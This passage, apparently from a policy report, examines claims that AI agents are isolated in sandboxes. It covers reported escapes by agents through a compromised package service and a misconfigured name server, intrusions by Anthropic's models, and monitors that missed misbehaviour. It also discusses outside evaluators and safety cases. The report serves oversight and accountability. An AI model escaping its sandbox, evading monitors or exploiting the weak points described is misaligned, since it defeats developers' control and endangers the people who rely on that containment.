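That rebuild also shows the limits of acting quickly, since the agents were soon back online. OpenAI says the rebuild cleared the agents' message board, which was some of the best evidence of what was happening. Petro Rabigh may have lost evidence of the first attack against it in a similar way.

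OpenAI says that its stricter environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model work it monitors. A developer racing its competitors therefore has a reason to skimp on both strict environments and monitoring.

The older cases are probably a better guide to where AI sandboxes will fail than to how long they will last. Agents can find a weakness sooner than most human attackers, but developers can also find it sooner than most carmakers could, and which of them finds it first depends largely on whether the developer is looking for it.

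### Five questions for an isolation claim

The failures in the table suggest what a customer or regulator should ask when a developer says that an agent cannot reach something.

1. Which connections exist, including those for updates, maintenance, monitoring and shared services?
2. What enforces each limit, and can the agent change it?
3. Who tested the running system, and did they have a reason to want it to fail?
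4. What triggers another test?
5. What happens if the barrier fails?

A good answer to one question does not make up for a missing answer to another. FirstEnergy could have described its firewall at Davis-Besse very well without mentioning the consultant's line.

OpenAI's August statement is useful to examine because it is specific. In it, OpenAI claims that taking over one task or supporting service is, by design, not enough for an agent to get out.

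| Question | What the August statement answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | OpenAI is removing shared services that might be vulnerable | Which connections remain |
| Enforcement | Stronger sandboxes for code that models write and for software that could be compromised by their output, plus network controls | Which limits rest on hardware and which on a setting that someone could change |
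| Testing | OpenAI has attacked its own environments and is investing in automated attacks by its models | Whether anyone outside OpenAI has tested them |
| Retesting | Tests are to become continuous, and more dangerous models need stricter protection | Whether a changed setting triggers a test before work resumes |
| Failure | Staff receive an alert and are expected to pause work if they cannot rule out a real breach within 30 minutes | Whether people outside OpenAI would hear about it, and when |

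OpenAI answers the last question most fully, as one would expect from a company that treats isolation as one layer of defense. It answers the question about connections least fully, though the older cases suggest looking there first. OpenAI could show an outside tester a list of connections under a confidentiality agreement, which would address the reasonable concern that publishing the list would help attackers.

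The claim also describes a design. In August, OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" the stronger requirements, and many tasks were paused until it could move them to the new environments. The failure of the misconfigured name server came a month later. Because OpenAI had not finished the work, the failure does not refute the claim, but it shows why the date of a claim matters.

OpenAI has since given a better answer about testing. In October, it disclosed the escapes that its own models had found, a kind of result that makers seldom publish about their own products. In November, it announced that researchers from an outside security company, Cathedral, would work alongside OpenAI's teams and use its models to challenge its defences. The planned exercise is meant to protect OpenAI's platforms, and the announcement does not say that Cathedral will attack the sandboxes used for training.

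### What outside testers may examine

Until autumn 2026, outsiders mostly had to take such claims on trust. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. He compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and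 repeatable tests matter as well as access. Boeing's tests of the 787 illustrate why repeatability matters.

METR publishes its own results, but Anthropic can remove some confidential information. Under the terms described in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. The review was about AI that speeds up AI research, so it provides no direct evidence about sandboxes, but it does show that METR can disagree with Anthropic in public. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

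The redactions still limit what outsiders can check. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about them, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied that the company could not supply the missing information. The reply acknowledged that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess (White, 2026).

Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

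The point about authority seems right. The US aviation regulator could order owners to disconnect the entertainment link on Bombardier's jets, whereas METR can only report what it finds. But reporting still has some value. Billy Rios had no authority over Hospira either, and Anthropic found the fourth intrusion by its models while gathering records for METR. The bank comparison is too strong, but an outsider's request for records can still make a company look at them.

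OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

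METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reward-based training run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitors. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals. These assignments could uncover a breach, but each is mainly about the models or the systems that monitor them rather than the network boundary.

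The rules on talking to staff may matter more than they appear to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to them and that none can read the company's internal messages.

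At both Hatch and OpenAI, some employees had seen warning signs, but the colleagues who most needed to know about them were unaware of them or did not understand them. An assessor who reads only approved documents could miss such signs too.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,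 promised in September.

### What a safety case adds

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI training. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

The benefit is easiest to see in an example. Suppose OpenAI had written a short safety case for its package service before July 2026, with the main claim that an agent in a test could not reach the internet. It might have rested on two supporting claims:

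- The package service is the only thing outside the sandbox that an agent can contact. The evidence would be a scan from inside the sandbox before each test.
- An agent that takes over the package service still cannot reach the internet. The evidence would be an exercise in which testers are handed control of the service and try to get out.

As far as is known, the first supporting claim was roughly true and the second was false. A test of the sandbox alone could have supported the first claim without providing any evidence about the second. Listing both claims alongside their evidence makes it easy to see that the second has none.

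A safety case can also be badly wrong. The letter to the FAA that described Swissair's entertainment system as harmless was a safety argument of a sort, and nobody caught its obvious mistakes. A safety case helps only if a competent reader looks for mistakes in it, which is a job for outside assessors. OpenAI says its first embedded assessments will complement its safety cases. The assessors can check whether the argument holds if OpenAI lets them see the evidence behind each claim. If it withholds some of that evidence, they may be able to report the gap, but the public would be in much the same position as in 2008, when the FAA said it had criteria for the 787 but did not list them.
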